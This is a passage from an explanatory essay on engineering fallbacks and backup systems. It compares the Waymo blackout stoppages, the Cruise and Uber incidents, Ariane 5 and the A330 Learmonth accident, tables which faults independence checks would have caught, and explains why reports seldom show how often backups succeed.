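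A simpler fallback that kept the car stationary would have spared the pedestrian the second injury, but a stationary car can also cause harm. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and Waymo robotaxis stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and had driven through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes send requests for remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that the replies were slow.

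A hazard analysis of a single car could reasonably rate stopping as safe, because a stopped car is unlikely to hit anyone. That analysis would not include the delays to ambulances and fire engines that many stopped cars can cause.

The power cut was a common cause of requests across the whole fleet. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every ten hours, and each request takes half a minute. One person could just about handle the average load. If a blackout makes each car ask every six minutes, handling the requests would take more than 80 people. Having more staff on call would help. Letting the cars handle more dark traffic signals without confirmation would also help, but it would give the driving software more authority.

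The two incidents have conflicting implications for design. Requiring a car to wait for a person to check it after a collision would have protected the pedestrian in 2023, but waiting for a person contributed to blocking the streets in 2025. A fallback therefore needs some information about its surroundings to select the less harmful action.

Shutting down part of a machine raises the same problem. After the loss of Ariane 5, the inquiry board recommended that no sensor be allowed to stop sending its best available data (ESA, *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*). At Learmonth, the faulty A330 unit kept sending data, and people were injured because it had marked false values as valid. A sensor can safely keep sending data only if it also reports how far the data can be trusted. The A330 unit could not have done this, because none of its built-in tests was designed to detect this kind of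 fault.

### Which faults would an independence check have found?

Engineers look for dependence between channels by tracing what they share, such as power supplies, processors, sensors and code. The table applies a similar check to the seven cases. Its last column lists changes that would probably have helped, though they are easier to identify in hindsight.

| Case | Would tracing shared parts have found the fault? | Change that would probably have helped |
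|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | Yes, both units ran the same software | Testing a real unit on the new trajectory, and continuing to send data after a software error |
| A330 near Learmonth | Only if the check covered the shared specification | Testing the filter with repeated spikes |
| Flight 903 | No | Checking for corrupted messages instead of extreme values |
| G-VATL | Yes, if engineers followed the low-fuel signal through the warning logic | Letting the low-fuel signal trigger a warning by itself |
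| Uber in Tempe | No, Volvo's system was separate but switched off | A rule for combining the two systems' braking commands, and radars that do not interfere |
| Cruise | No | Staying still until the car can rule out a trapped person |
| Waymo | No, each car could pass separately | Planning for many cars needing help at the same time |

In the cases marked "no", the harm would still have occurred even if the parts had been completely independent. The display computers on flight 903 followed their rule correctly, and Uber's system waited one second because its designers had programmed it to. The errors were in decisions about what counts as a fault, when to act and which action is safe.

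To find such errors, engineers have to question each rule for switching or shutting down. For each rule, they can look for real events that would produce the readings that trigger the fallback, as a violent roll did on flight 903, and for situations in which the fallback would make things worse. They can then stage those situations with the real monitor and backup in place. This would not find every error. Airbus missed the flaw in the A330's filter despite reviews, a safety assessment, simulations and tests.

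### The accidents that did not happen

These cases cannot show how often backups fail, because investigators rarely study the emergencies that a backup resolved. Suppose one backup prevents 990 accidents in 1,000 emergencies, and another prevents 10 in 20. Each leaves ten accidents, and the reports might look much the same, even though the first backup has a coverage of 99% and the second only 50%.

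The A330 accident was the only known case of the filter commanding a pitch-down in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s. Investigators judged that rate acceptable under the certification rules, which class such an event as hazardous rather than catastrophic. The filter had presumably blocked many bad readings over those hours without anyone noticing. The same unit on the same aircraft had produced similar spikes in September 2006 without upsetting the flight.

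Official reports are also biased in the other direction, because they seldom cover a needless stop that annoys passengers or a backup that has been switched off for months without being needed. By the time of the Tempe crash, Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and nobody would have noticed a monitor that was slow to act on any trip without an emergency.

Operators could correct for both biases by recording every time a monitor intervened or a backup took over, including the times that ended well, and by regularly staging emergencies to test whether the backup still works. Without such records, an investigator can explain why a backup failed but not how often it fails in emergencies.
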